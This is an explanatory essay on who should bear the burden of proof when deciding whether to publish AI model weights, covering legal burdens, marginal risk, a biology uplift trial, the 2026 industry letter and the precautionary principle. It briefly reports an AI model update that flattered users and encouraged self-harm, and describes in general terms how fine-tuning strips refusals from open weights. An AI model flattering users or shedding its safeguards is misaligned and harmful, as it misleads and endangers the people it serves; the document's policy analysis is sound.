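# Default rules and the burden of proof for releasing AI model weights

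## What a release default is and who carries the burden of proof

A release default is the rule that determines whether an AI developer publishes a model's weights when nobody can show whether publication is safe or dangerous. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they determine how it responds to an input such as a question. Some developers release open weights, which anyone can download, while others keep the weights closed on their own servers and let customers use the model remotely. The choice has become a matter of public policy. In July 2026, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights, according to the CBS News article *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Anthropic, whose Claude models are closed, did not join them.

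An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whether or not its training data and code are public. A closed model is available only through its developer's service. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science that more than 100 experts helped prepare, describes levels of access ranging from models that nobody outside the company can use, through chatbots and programming interfaces, to the release of weights, data and code together. "Open source" usually means more than open weights. Its standard definition also requires an account of the training data, which none of the sixteen notable open releases examined in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) provided. The missing data hardly matters to the dispute over release, because the weights are enough to run a model and change it.

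### What changes once the weights are public

Anyone who holds a model's weights can train it further on their own data (fine-tuning), compress it to run on cheaper hardware, or merge it with another model. NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, reviewed open-weight models under a 2023 executive order and noted that such changes typically take far less skill and computing power than training a model from scratch. Speakers of a minority language can adapt a model to their language, and a hospital can run one on site without sending patient records to the developer. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that after the Chinese company DeepSeek published its R1 model, outside researchers could do safety work on a system close to the best of its day.

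The same access lets people remove the safeguards that stop a model from helping with harmful tasks. Some safeguards are separate filters that screen the model's inputs and outputs, and a user who runs the model privately can leave them off. Others are refusals that the developer trained into the weights, and further fine-tuning undoes them. In *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Steph Guerra, who leads RAND's work on AI and biotechnology, calls this step trivial and low-cost for the open-weight models her team tested. Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models, lists more than 8,000 models under the search term "abliterated", which means stripped of refusals. Closed models have a milder form of the same weakness, since users find wordings that get round the refusals, but the developer can still close an account or tighten a filter.

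A developer cannot recall model weights once they are published. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of its closed models, and restored the previous version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI open-weight model with over 3 million downloads a month, which the company cannot roll back in the same way. A hosting site can delete its copy, which Bengio and colleagues think is a real obstacle to casual misusers, but people who already have the weights can keep and share them. Mistral AI, a French developer, released its Mixtral 8x7B model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party controls.

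Developers also lose the ability to monitor use when they release weights. Anthropic learned that people had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, and it banned the accounts. It was able to detect this partly because the requests ran through its own system. If those people had put the same questions to downloaded weights on their own machine, no company would have seen them. A developer that releases weights by mistake therefore can't correct the mistake and loses most of its means of noticing it, so any proof people want has to come before release.

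### Who has to prove what

Courts regularly have to decide questions that the evidence doesn't settle. New York Courts' *What is burden of proof?* gives the law dictionary's definition, which is that the burden of proof determines which side loses when there is no evidence on a question or the answer is too hard to find. The term covers two duties. A party with the burden of production must present enough evidence to make the question worth deciding. A party with the burden of persuasion must convince whoever decides, and loses if doubt remains.

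These duties can fall on opposite sides. Prakken and Sartor, in *A Logical Analysis of Burdens of Proof*, use the example of a murder trial in which the accused pleads self-defence. He must produce some evidence for it, and the prosecution must then persuade the court that he did not act in self-defence. If reasonable doubt remains, he is acquitted, but this does not mean that the court believes him. Failing to prove a claim does not show that the claim is false, which people arguing over AI tests easily forget.

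The standard of proof is the strength of evidence needed to meet a burden. A prosecutor has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, while a civil claimant only has to show that the claim is more probable than not. Some say a "scintilla" of evidence is enough to meet the burden of production.

For model weights, a presumption of openness lets the developer publish unless someone shows that the risk is unacceptable, so the objector carries the burden of persuasion. Under a precautionary default, the weights stay private until the developer shows that release is acceptably safe. Mixed rules, such as presumptions that enough contrary evidence can rebut, lie between the two. Here too there is a case for separating the burden of producing evidence from the burden of persuasion, because before release the developer has the model and the test results, while an objector has little from which to produce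 evidence. A rule could require the developer to run tests and hand over the results but leave the burden of persuasion on the objector.

How much evidence the rule requires is a further choice, and it can matter more than the choice of who must supply it.

| | Low standard of proof | High standard of proof |
|---|---|---|
| Developer must persuade | Some credible evidence of safety is enough to publish | The weights stay private until tests all but exclude serious danger |
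| Objector must persuade | Some credible evidence of danger is enough to stop publication | The developer publishes unless the objector all but proves serious danger |

A low standard of proof can reverse the effects that the names of the two defaults suggest. If a model has a few reassuring test results and one worrying one, a developer who bears the burden can meet it with the reassuring results, and the model is released. If an objector bears the burden instead, the worrying result is enough to meet it, and the model is withheld. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), which proposes a tiered approach to release, bases decisions on *demonstrated safety*, but that phrase only indicates who must demonstrate safety, not how much evidence is enough.

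The analogy with a court breaks down in one respect, because a judge is not a party to the case. Most risk management in AI remains voluntary, as Bengio and colleagues note, so the developer that wants to publish the weights commonly also decides whether it has met the burden of proof.

### Marginal risk, uplift and the two errors

Whoever carries the burden of proof in this dispute usually has to prove a claim about marginal risk, the risk that a release adds beyond what existing models and other tools already make possible. NTIA counts a risk as marginal only if it is greater with open weights than with closed ones, greater than the risk from other technologies such as search engines, and additional to the risk from models already public. The last condition follows from the fact that release is irreversible, so a restriction does little about weights already in circulation. NTIA also warns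 against using the test to justify publishing an unsafe model merely because equally unsafe ones exist.

Uplift is narrower and easier to measure. It is how much access to a model increases a person's success at a harmful task. Researchers estimate it by giving one group the model and another group only a baseline, typically the internet, and comparing how well they do.

Both quantities are differences, so they depend on the baseline. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), a model that only repeats what cheap tools already offer adds minimal risk, but the framework also acknowledges that most current evaluations do not make this comparison systematically. Bengio and colleagues raise the further problem that small increases in risk can accumulate. If each of ten successive releases raised some risk by 5 percent over the previous level, each step would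 look tolerable, but the risk would end up 63 percent higher than at the start.

Whoever decides on a release can err by releasing a dangerous model or by withholding a safe one. Better evidence reduces both errors, while a default only determines which one people will make when the evidence is inconclusive. In those cases, a presumption of openness risks releasing dangerous models, and a precautionary default risks withholding safe ones. A dangerous release can't be undone, though its harm may eventually become visible. A developer can correct a needless withholding by publishing the model later, but hardly anyone will press for this because nobody can point to the research the model would have made possible. How the two errors compare numerically depends on how likely the model is to be dangerous and how much harm each error would do.

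### A trial that left the question open

The largest public trial of uplift in dual-use biology is an example of an undecided case. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) put 153 people with minimal laboratory experience in a working laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The participants' tasks together modelled the procedure for building a virus from its known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly gave 77 participants access to the internet and leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and gave the other 76 access to the internet alone. The models ran without the classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests.

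Four people in the group with AI completed the core sequence (5.2 percent), compared with five in the internet group (6.6 percent). The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. With only nine completions in all, the data are compatible with language models cutting a novice's chances to about a quarter or more than doubling them. Hong and colleagues then pooled the results of all the tasks in a statistical model that they built after the fact. They estimated that the success rate with AI on a typical task was 1.42 times the internet-only rate, with a 95 percent range from 0.74 to 2.62, and that there was an 85.5 percent probability that the language models helped at all.

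Suppose a developer wants to publish the weights of an equally capable model and has only this trial as evidence. Even if both sides agree on the trial's results, the outcome depends on the default rule. Under a presumption of openness, the developer can publish because the objector has not shown an unacceptable risk. A precautionary default would keep the weights private because the developer has not shown that release is acceptably safe.

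The outcome also depends on the standard of proof and the proposition to be proved. If the objector had only to show that the model more probably than not gives a novice some help, 85.5 percent would easily be enough. If the developer had only to show that the model does not triple a novice's success on a typical task, the upper limit of 2.62 would probably be enough. Neither side could use the trial to prove much about marginal risk, because the comparison group had no language models, whereas a would-be attacker in 2026 can already download several.

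### Why thin evidence is the normal condition

Results like these are common. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several major developers added safeguards to new models because their own tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices seeking biological weapons.

Part of the reason is that the tests are new. Before the trial by Hong and colleagues, hands-on laboratory studies were rare, and those that existed were short or had at most ten or so participants. Conducting a realistic study of weapons work, or even publishing one, could also violate national security law or the Biological Weapons Convention, so researchers substitute harmless procedures that resemble the dangerous ones. These studies measure only one stage of an attack. An attacker would still have to obtain materials, build and test the agent, and release it. Guerra says that testing the risk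 from end to end is so hard that researchers rely on snapshots.

Waiting for experience is of limited help because the harms that people fear most are rare. Thirty comparable releases without a catastrophe would still be compatible, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, with a nearly one in ten chance of catastrophe per release. NTIA similarly noted that research on models already public gives a baseline for the next model but cannot measure its risks in advance, so the evidence that would justify a restriction may appear only after the release.

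Models' capabilities also change between evaluations. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) reports a re-examination of the 2025 trial by the biosecurity group SecureBio and RAND, based on the participants' chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. In one task, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA and then join them. Of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials, the original analysis counted 56 as requesting the correct ones. The notebooks showed that only 29 went on to use the right pieces with the right method, and 12 of those succeeded. Some failures that looked like a lack of practical skill may therefore have come from bad advice, and the 2026 models examined in the paper no longer make several of the mistakes behind that advice. Rodriguez and colleagues expect that a new trial could find greater uplift. A developer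 that cited the 2025 result as proof that a 2026 model is safe would be relying in part on errors that the newer model does not make.

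## The case for openness as the default

Advocates of a presumption of openness agree that the evidence leaves most release decisions unsettled. They think this counts against restriction, because whoever wants to keep a technology from the public should have to give good reasons. The AI Frontiers guest commentary *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) makes this case in detail. It responded to decisions by OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI had published gpt-oss, its first open language model in five years, and two days later released the more capable GPT-5 without its weights. Meta, long a champion of open models, had delayed its largest one and cited "novel safety concerns" as a reason to withhold its best systems. The author concluded that the industry was settling on an unspoken rule of publishing models that lag behind the frontier (the most capable systems of the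 day) and keeping frontier models closed.

### From thin evidence to open weights

The argument starts from the principle that governments should permit powerful open models by default, and restrict them only if they pose an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures cannot reduce. The author treats confidence as a component of risk, alongside probability and consequences, so a speculative estimate counts for less than a well-supported one. A restriction would need evidence above some minimum level of confidence, which the author does not specify.

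The next premise is that current estimates fall below the threshold. The author cites the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report, which found no scientific consensus on the risk of AI manipulating public opinion and said it was unclear how AI affects people seeking pandemic pathogens in the real world. The author adds that even the best models of the time gave bad actors only negligible advantages.

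The case for openness also assumes that the developer's safeguards are only one layer of protection. Companies that build applications can screen their users' prompts, banks can block suspicious payments, security firms can fix software flaws, and suppliers of fertiliser or synthetic DNA can control who buys from them. They can still do so after someone has removed a downloaded model's refusals.

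The last premise is that withholding weights does harm. If the best models stay closed, businesses, researchers and public agencies will have to rent them from a few companies and will be unable to inspect or adapt them, a condition the author calls "digital feudalism". Legal restrictions would make this more likely, because a closed developer can comply with a licensing or liability rule far more easily than an open developer, who cannot control what others do with the weights.

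The conclusion depends on the last two premises as much as the first two. Without other layers of protection, even a low-confidence estimate of a catastrophe would be alarming. If withholding weights had only minor downsides, waiting for better evidence would do no harm.

The author concedes that an open model is easier to misuse than the same model kept closed, that its developer may be unable to withdraw it, and that the controls at OpenAI and Anthropic measurably lower some risks. The author also accepts that governments could, if necessary, require frontier developers to obtain an outside evaluation before release, share the findings with a body such as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and document a considered release decision. In legal terms, such a requirement would put the burden of production on the developer but leave the burden of persuasion on whoever wants to restrict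 the model, so a developer whose evaluation was inconclusive could still publish.

The author defends these duties by comparing them with practice in healthcare, transport and the nuclear industry. But regulators in those industries do more than read documents. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a legal analysis that favours restricting dangerous models, explains that makers of drugs, aircraft and reactors need approval before selling or operating them. The comparison therefore supports a stricter rule than the author's.

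### Marginal risk in six steps

The claim that evidence of danger is weak has a method behind it. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out six steps that an analysis of misuse should complete before anyone concludes that open models add to a risk. (A foundation model is a general-purpose model that others can build on.) They applied the steps to software that automatically finds security flaws in other software:

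1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and how. Here the attackers range from lone hackers to states, and they want to find flaws they can exploit.
2. Establish the existing risk without open models. Attackers have long used fuzzers, which feed a program unexpected inputs until it fails, and they need only one usable flaw.
3. Establish the existing defences. Defenders run the same tools on their own systems, build in several layers of protection and pay outsiders to report flaws.
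4. Look for evidence of marginal risk. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which attackers had succeeded with an open model. They also doubted that closed models were much safer here, since a provider can't easily tell an attacker's request from a security engineer's.
5. Ask how easily society could defend against the new risk. Language models had already extended the reach of a popular fuzzer.
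6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. The analysis assumes that defenders will keep their better access to the best tools, and that more capable models will not dramatically shift the balance towards attackers.

Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk low in that case, but the same steps led them to call it considerable, and hard to defend against, for sexual images of real people made without their consent. Photo-editing software had long made such images possible, but users could fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person and then share the tuned model with people who had no skill. There were already victims, and some of the models ran on a phone. The framework therefore does not always favour openness.

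Kapoor and colleagues then scored seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse, and found the analysis incomplete in six. The exception was a 2023 study of child sexual abuse material, which measured how common computer-generated images were on the relevant forums and traced most of them to an open model. By contrast, a study of pandemic pathogens described the threat clearly but did not estimate the risk of bioterrorism without AI or compare the model with information on the internet. They stress that a study with such gaps may still be right, but it can't on its own show that open models increase the risk.

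The six steps don't assign a burden of proof. A regulator could require a developer to complete them before publishing, and the six incomplete studies wouldn't help that developer either, because they don't show that the marginal risk is low. But Kapoor and colleagues advise policymakers to consider further intervention once researchers have reduced the uncertainty, if they find a marginal risk large enough to warrant concern. Until then, developers can keep publishing. Few people have good data on how often an attack would happen without AI, so whoever has to supply that baseline will often fail. Under this advice, the side seeking a restriction has to supply it.

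The findings date from February 2024 and concern models such as Llama 2 and Stable Diffusion. To illustrate the cybersecurity case, Kapoor and colleagues showed that ChatGPT and Llama 2 could each spot a flaw in a short piece of code, but this is weak evidence about systems that can carry out long attacks. They expected the risk to change as capabilities and defences changed. They also warned that the framework can't be used to decide whether to release a model, because it doesn't weigh risks against benefits and leaves out dangers that nobody has yet thought of.

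### The industry letter of July 2026

By the summer of 2026 the dispute had moved to Washington. Shepard (2026) reports in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* that the Chinese startup Moonshot AI had unveiled Kimi K3, an open-weight model it said rivalled the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. Policymakers began to talk of cracking down on Chinese AI. Microsoft's open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), followed a week later and mentions neither China nor Moonshot. The letter started with 25 signatories, according to The News International's *Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft defend open-weight AI against proposed US bans*. Willison (2026) reports in *Open letters about AI development* that it had 235 by August 2.

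The signatories acknowledge that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that a developer loses control of them, but they reject prohibition as the remedy. They write that openness allows for "protections tied to real and demonstrated harms" in place of an assumption that closed systems are safer. This is a stricter standard of proof than the one in the AI Frontiers commentary. A well-supported forecast could reach a minimum level of confidence before anyone was hurt, whereas a demonstrated harm has, on the natural reading, already happened. The letter also opposes "premature restrictions" without explaining what would make a restriction timely.

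Its main safety argument is that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable capability to detect and rehearse attacks. The signatories also argue that many independent teams will find more weaknesses than one company can. The first point is in tension with the commentary's claim, eleven months earlier, that models give bad actors only negligible advantages.

Zvi had answered a similar argument in *The Once And Future Fable #5*, shortly before the letter appeared. He wrote that it is bad for attackers and defenders to have the same model, but worse for attackers to have the better one. Defenders would do best with a head start, which a developer can give them by offering a closed model to selected institutions first. Advocates would have to reply that the developer's selection will leave out the small firms and volunteer programmers who maintain much of the software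 that attackers target. That is plausible, but it supports wide access for defenders more directly than it supports publishing weights to everyone on the same day.

Many of the letter's signatories would profit from the policy they recommend. Shepard notes that wider adoption of open models could increase sales of chips from companies like Nvidia. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* explains that any company with servers can sell access to an open model, and gives as examples Amazon, Microsoft, Together AI and Fireworks, all of which signed the letter. The letter also defends distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs, which makes it cheaper to catch up with a leading developer. Anthropic, which has the opposite interest, replied to the letter that it had never advocated a ban on open weights. OpenAI signed later even though it concentrates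 on closed models, so commercial interest does not account for every signature. The signatories' interests are still a reason to check the letter's factual claims against other sources, especially as the letter cites no studies for them.

### Concentration of power

The argument about power does not depend on how dangerous models are. Kapoor and colleagues point out that the developer of a closed model alone decides what the model may do, for every user. With open weights, others can change the model's behaviour. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, extends the argument to state power, arguing that open models make it harder for a government to interfere with people's access to information. It considers the loss of liberty and innovation from government restrictions a greater risk at present than the security risk of open models.

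*Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* (Krikorian, 2026) makes an economic version of the argument. Krikorian is chief technology officer at Mozilla, which signed the letter. Drawing on Mozilla's report on open-source AI, he writes that open models do about a third of the world's AI work but collect about 4 percent of the money. He thinks the closed companies are defending this gap through policy, pricing and technology. He also remarks that the loudest safety warnings came just as models were becoming cheap, though he says this is not evidence of a conspiracy.

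Supporters of openness have identified weak points in this argument. The AI Frontiers author admits that frontier models cost so much to train that perhaps only a few companies with other profitable businesses will be able to give them away, and only for a time. Kapoor and colleagues doubt that open models will loosen the concentrated markets for chips and computing power, and they call the economic benefits largely undocumented. In *NTIA's Balanced Approach*, Venzke (2024), a lawyer for the American Civil Liberties Union, warns that concentration elsewhere may cancel out the competition that open weights create. Krikorian believes that power is moving from models to the software around them, which controls what an application can access, remember and do. If he is right, a company could dominate that software even if all model weights were public.

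The commentary requires confident evidence of danger before it will accept a restriction, but digital feudalism is also a prediction. If speculative harms count for less, this one should too. The commentary's evidence includes the number of modified versions that developers have shared, more than 140,000 for Meta's Llama and 160,000 for Alibaba's Qwen. These figures show that people want to adapt models, but not how much worse off those people would be if open models were a year behind the frontier.

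Advocates can answer that the two predictions do not start with equal burdens of proof, because in a free society people normally need no permission to publish. This is a principle about liberty, so no experiment on models could refute it. Some advocates in the United States think the Constitution already contains this principle.

### Are published weights protected speech?

The First Amendment bars the government from abridging the freedom of speech, so if publishing weights is speech, the government has to justify any restriction on it. The digital-rights group CDT (2024) and the Abundance Institute, in its *Public Interest Comment* (2024), both cited this limit in submissions to NTIA.

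The idea goes back to the 1990s, when export rules required Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, to get a licence before sharing an encryption program. A federal appeals panel held that the program's source code was speech, since cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to each other. The ruling never became binding because the court withdrew it for a rehearing and the government settled, but other courts later adopted much of its reasoning (Rozenshtein 2024, *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*).

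Lawyers disagree about whether that reasoning extends to weights. Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, argues that a language model encodes a body of human writing that people selected and weighted, much as an editor compiles an anthology. He considers it irrelevant that people can't read the weights, since they can't read the raw data of a digital photograph either. He would apply strict scrutiny, under which the state must show that its law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Rozenshtein, writing a few months earlier, holds that weights mainly instruct a machine. He cites fellow law professor Orin Kerr's observation that handing someone a new padlock may be the best way to explain it, but that doesn't make padlocks speech.

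Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein (2024), in *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, add that even if weights had some expressive content, courts would probably apply a more lenient test. The state would have to show that the law serves a substantial interest unrelated to suppressing expression and restricts speech no more than that interest requires. They think a law against releasing models that could help cause mass casualties would pass this test. The experts also disagree about which part of an AI system has the better claim to protection. Paradis gives weights more protection than the algorithms that run them, while Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably covers the algorithms and not the weights.

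No court had ruled on model weights as of summer 2026, according to SAN's *The US has classified code as weapons before*. The closest recent ruling concerns files for 3D-printing guns. Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes such files, and New Jersey made it a crime to distribute them to unlicensed residents. In February 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of the company's challenge. Krause (2026), writing for the court in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, said that some code is speech but that "purely functional code with no actual or intended expressive use" is not, and that the company had not supplied enough facts to tell which kind its files were. Everytown Law, a gun-control group that welcomed the result, interprets the ruling as placing the burden on whoever claims protection for code (*In Groundbreaking Decision, Third Circuit Finds No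 Constitutional Barrier to Regulating Distribution*). Defense Distributed (2026) has asked the Supreme Court to review the case, arguing that appeals courts are now split. In September the Court ordered New Jersey to respond, according to Edwards (2026), in *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case*.

If courts treated weights in the same way, the publisher would first have to show that the weights are expressive. If it succeeded, the burden would shift to the state to justify its restriction. That would create a strong presumption of openness, because a state with inconclusive evidence would probably lose under strict scrutiny. A state with good evidence might still win, since Paradis notes that some national security laws have survived strict scrutiny. The First Amendment binds only American governments, so it gives nobody a right to weights that OpenAI or Meta decides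 to keep.

### If harm has to come first

The most common objection to the case for openness is that a lack of evidence of harm is not evidence that harm is low. The AI Frontiers commentary infers one from the other. The safety report it cites describes several risks as unclear or disputed, which undermines confident reassurance as much as confident alarm. The commentary nevertheless describes the advantages to bad actors as negligible.

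Treating confidence as a component of risk makes this worse, because the estimate then shrinks when analysts know less. Suppose an analyst thinks the chance of a disaster from some release is equally likely to be 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000. The average is about 1 in 200, which is five times higher than 1 in 1,000, the midpoint on a scale of powers of ten. The analyst's uncertainty therefore raises the estimate. A requirement of confidence is easier to defend as a limit on officials, who might otherwise ban whatever they can imagine going wrong, but in that role it doesn't measure how dangerous the model is.

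The other serious objection is that evidence of harm may arrive only after it is too late to withhold the weights. Stability AI released the image model Stable Diffusion with its weights in August 2022. Users got round its filters, and pornographic images resembling real people spread quickly. By February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues had enough evidence to call the marginal risk considerable, but they also concluded that stopping the spread of the models was generally no longer feasible. The evidence could still justify other measures, such as action against models tailored to make these images. Such later measures would be less useful after a single catastrophe. Mark and Scher observe that governments have usually acted after disasters, as when the United States created its aviation regulator in response to a 1956 mid-air collision, and they fear that with misaligned AI a reaction may come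 too late.

Krikorian replies that the power to revoke access is worth less than it seems, because it is a term in a company's contract with its customers, and the people Anthropic's chief executive warns about "were never customers". This goes too far, since Anthropic has banned users of its own service over possible biological weapons work. His stronger point is that many of the companies publishing highly capable weights are outside the US government's reach. An American rule would not have stopped the release of Kimi K3, and withholding a model that is no better than one already public achieves little. But this argument works only for models that add nothing dangerous to what is already available. The AI Frontiers article argues for openness at the frontier, where a new model may be more capable than any that people can already download.

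Advocates also reply that the harm from published weights can be limited even though publication cannot be reversed, because banks, software firms and DNA suppliers can strengthen their defences afterwards. How well this works depends on the threat. A software company can fix a flaw within days of learning about it, but the fix protects only the customers who install it. A DNA supplier can screen orders and refuse dangerous ones, but a buyer can get around this by finding one supplier that does not screen.

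Advocates can add that waiting also does lasting damage. Krikorian compares the present with the early internet, when developers chose open standards over private networks, and he warns that the chance to make such a choice does not last. If a few companies entrench themselves while regulators wait for proof of safety, publishing the weights later might not reverse that. This is the advocates' best answer to the objection that release is irreversible, but it depends on their prediction that a few companies will come to dominate, and the evidence for that is thin.

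The commentary's own account of risk also weakens its case for ending the delay between closed and open models. Its author writes that the risks of models behind the frontier are "increasingly well understood", while those at the frontier may be unfamiliar. One reason for the difference is that a company running a model as a closed service for some months can see how people try to misuse it before anyone publishes weights of similar capability. The delay is therefore one of the few ways to demonstrate a harm before it becomes irreversible.

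### What would change the advocates' minds

The advocates describe only in general terms what would change their minds. The AI Frontiers author would accept a restriction if confident evidence showed a risk that outweighed the benefits and that less burdensome measures could not reduce. Kapoor and colleagues want evidence of a significant marginal risk, and their first suggested intervention is to strengthen the systems that attackers would target. The signatories of the Microsoft letter refer to demonstrated harms. None of them gives a number or says who would judge whether the evidence was sufficient. The Manhattan Institute comes closer to a testable condition. It wants American companies to publish capable models on a predictable schedule, but only after the models pass independent risk evaluations, which puts part of the burden of proof on the developer.

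The premises of the case for openness commit its advocates to accepting more than actual harm as evidence of risk. Kapoor and colleagues based their low estimate for cybersecurity on the assumption that defenders would keep their advantage, so evidence that attackers were gaining more from open models than defenders would remove its basis. A controlled study could do the same for biology if it compared a new model with the open models people can already download, found a large increase in success, and tested whether suppliers' checks would stop the people the model had helped. Such a study would meet the demand for a baseline and could be finished before release. An advocate who still insisted on waiting for actual victims would be applying a rule that no evidence available before release could satisfy.

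Evidence about power matters too. If businesses and researchers could get most of what they need from open models a few months behind the frontier, or from closed services that let outsiders inspect and adapt them, withholding the newest weights would do much less harm than the commentary assumes. Economists could measure this by comparing prices, rates of switching between providers, and the performance of adapted models in places where the delay is short and places where it is long. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues asked competition regulators to start measuring such benefits. Advocates who rely on the speech argument could accept all of those findings and still oppose a ban, because their argument is about what the state may forbid, however large or small the benefits of openness are.

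## The case for requiring demonstrated safety

Supporters of a precautionary default believe that when tests are inconclusive, a developer should keep its weights private until it has shown that release is acceptably safe. Their reasoning comes from the precautionary principle, a family of rules for products and activities that might do serious harm before scientists can tell whether they will. *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) traces the principle to German environmental policy of the 1970s and finds variations on it in at least fourteen international documents.

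### Weak and strong precaution

The United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992) contains the weak form of the precautionary principle, which holds that governments facing threats of serious or irreversible damage should not postpone cost-effective measures merely because they lack full scientific certainty. This rule lets a government act on incomplete evidence, but it doesn't give anyone the burden of proof. A government could follow it and still presume that weights may be published, as long as it did not insist on certainty before restricting a dangerous model.

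The strong form of the precautionary principle assigns the burden of proof to the proponent of an activity. In January 1998, 32 scientists, lawyers, activists and others met at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin, and agreed that proponents should bear this burden when an activity threatens health or the environment. SEHN's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), an account by the network that convened the meeting, adds that those responsible for an activity "must vouch for its harmlessness". The agreed statement does not specify how strong the proof must be, although the word "harmlessness" in SEHN's account suggests zero risk. The statement also calls for an open and democratic process that includes the people affected and examines every alternative, including no action.

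Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, defends a narrower version. He would presume in favour of regulation only when a threat is serious. The activity's proponent could overcome the presumption by meeting a standard the legislature had set in advance, such as "no substantial risk" or benefits that outweigh the risks. Until then, the government could impose anything from a warning label to a complete ban.

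His main argument is that requiring companies to demonstrate safety gives them an incentive to produce safety data. Under the US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, the Environmental Protection Agency had to prove that a chemical posed an "unreasonable risk" before restricting it, but the act did not require manufacturers to assess risks routinely. The agency therefore lacked basic toxicity data on most chemicals in consumer goods. In 1991 a federal appeals court struck down its ban on most uses of asbestos, and over the next twenty years the agency did not use that power against any other chemical already on the market. Drug makers, by contrast, produce safety data because they cannot sell a new drug without it.

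An AI developer can face the same incentive. If it may publish unless someone proves danger, a test that finds danger could block the release, while skipping the test would not. The AI Frontiers commentary's proposal to let governments require an outside evaluation would partly correct this. But a developer that also had to use the results to persuade someone that release was safe would have a reason to choose informative tests, because an inconclusive one would leave its weights private.

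### Sunstein's objection

Sunstein argues that the strong form of the precautionary principle gives no guidance because it forbids every option. Strict rules on new drugs keep dangerous ones off the market, but they also delay drugs that would save lives. A ban on nuclear power can lead a country to burn more coal. If the possibility of serious harm is enough to rule out an action, it rules out regulation as well as the activity being regulated. He thinks people miss this because they notice new and vivid dangers more readily than benefits they never receive.

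The objection applies to model weights because withholding a model may leave a hospital's network defenders without a tool they need, or help a few companies gain lasting control over an important technology. Anyone who calls withholding the cautious choice has to explain why these dangers matter less than misuse.

Sachs replies that Sunstein attacked an extreme version of the principle. Sunstein takes it to require regulation of any risk with some scientific plausibility, even when the evidence is speculative and the costs are high. Sachs points out that American drug regulation has put the burden of proof on manufacturers for decades while the country developed the world's most innovative and profitable pharmaceutical industry. This shows that such a rule can work without paralysing an industry, but not that it prevents more deaths than it causes, since an industry can flourish even if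 many patients die waiting for approvals.

Sunstein and Sachs are closer than their language suggests. Sunstein writes that "everything depends" on what the party carrying the burden must show once it shifts. Sachs agrees that the principle leaves this open, and wants legislatures to settle it. He also concedes that the strong form does not suit every risk, and that lawsuits after the event can adequately address harms that affect few people.

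### Precaution under conditions

In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried to specify when precaution makes sense. He borrowed John Rawls's conditions for choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The people deciding must lack reliable probabilities and care little about gains above the minimum that caution guarantees, and the other options must be ones that could have unacceptable outcomes. Gardiner added that these outcomes must be realistic, which rules out merely imagined dangers.

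Releasing a highly capable model probably meets the condition about probabilities, because nobody has a reliable estimate of the chance that its weights will lead to a pandemic. Mass death would meet the condition about unacceptable outcomes, but spam would not. Whether the danger is realistic depends on the model. A small model that can't answer basic questions about virology is not a credible route to a biological weapon, however people use it.

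The condition about gains is the hardest to meet, since advocates of openness care a great deal about them. Supporters of precaution can answer that the relevant gain is only the difference between publishing these weights and the best safer alternative. For example, a hospital that can run last year's open model does not lose the whole value of open AI when a developer withholds this year's. But if withholding let a few companies entrench themselves, the loss could itself become unacceptable. Both options would then have a terrible worst case, and someone would have to compare them. The case for caution also requires that withholding weights protect against the worst outcome, and it does little to prevent that outcome if comparable weights are already public.

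In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2014), Daniel Steel answers the charge of paralysis more directly. He asks those who use the principle to state what kind of harm, and how much evidence of it, should trigger a precaution, and then to apply the same test to the precaution itself. If the test rules out the precaution, they need a different test or a different precaution. Among the precautions that pass, they should prefer the less costly.

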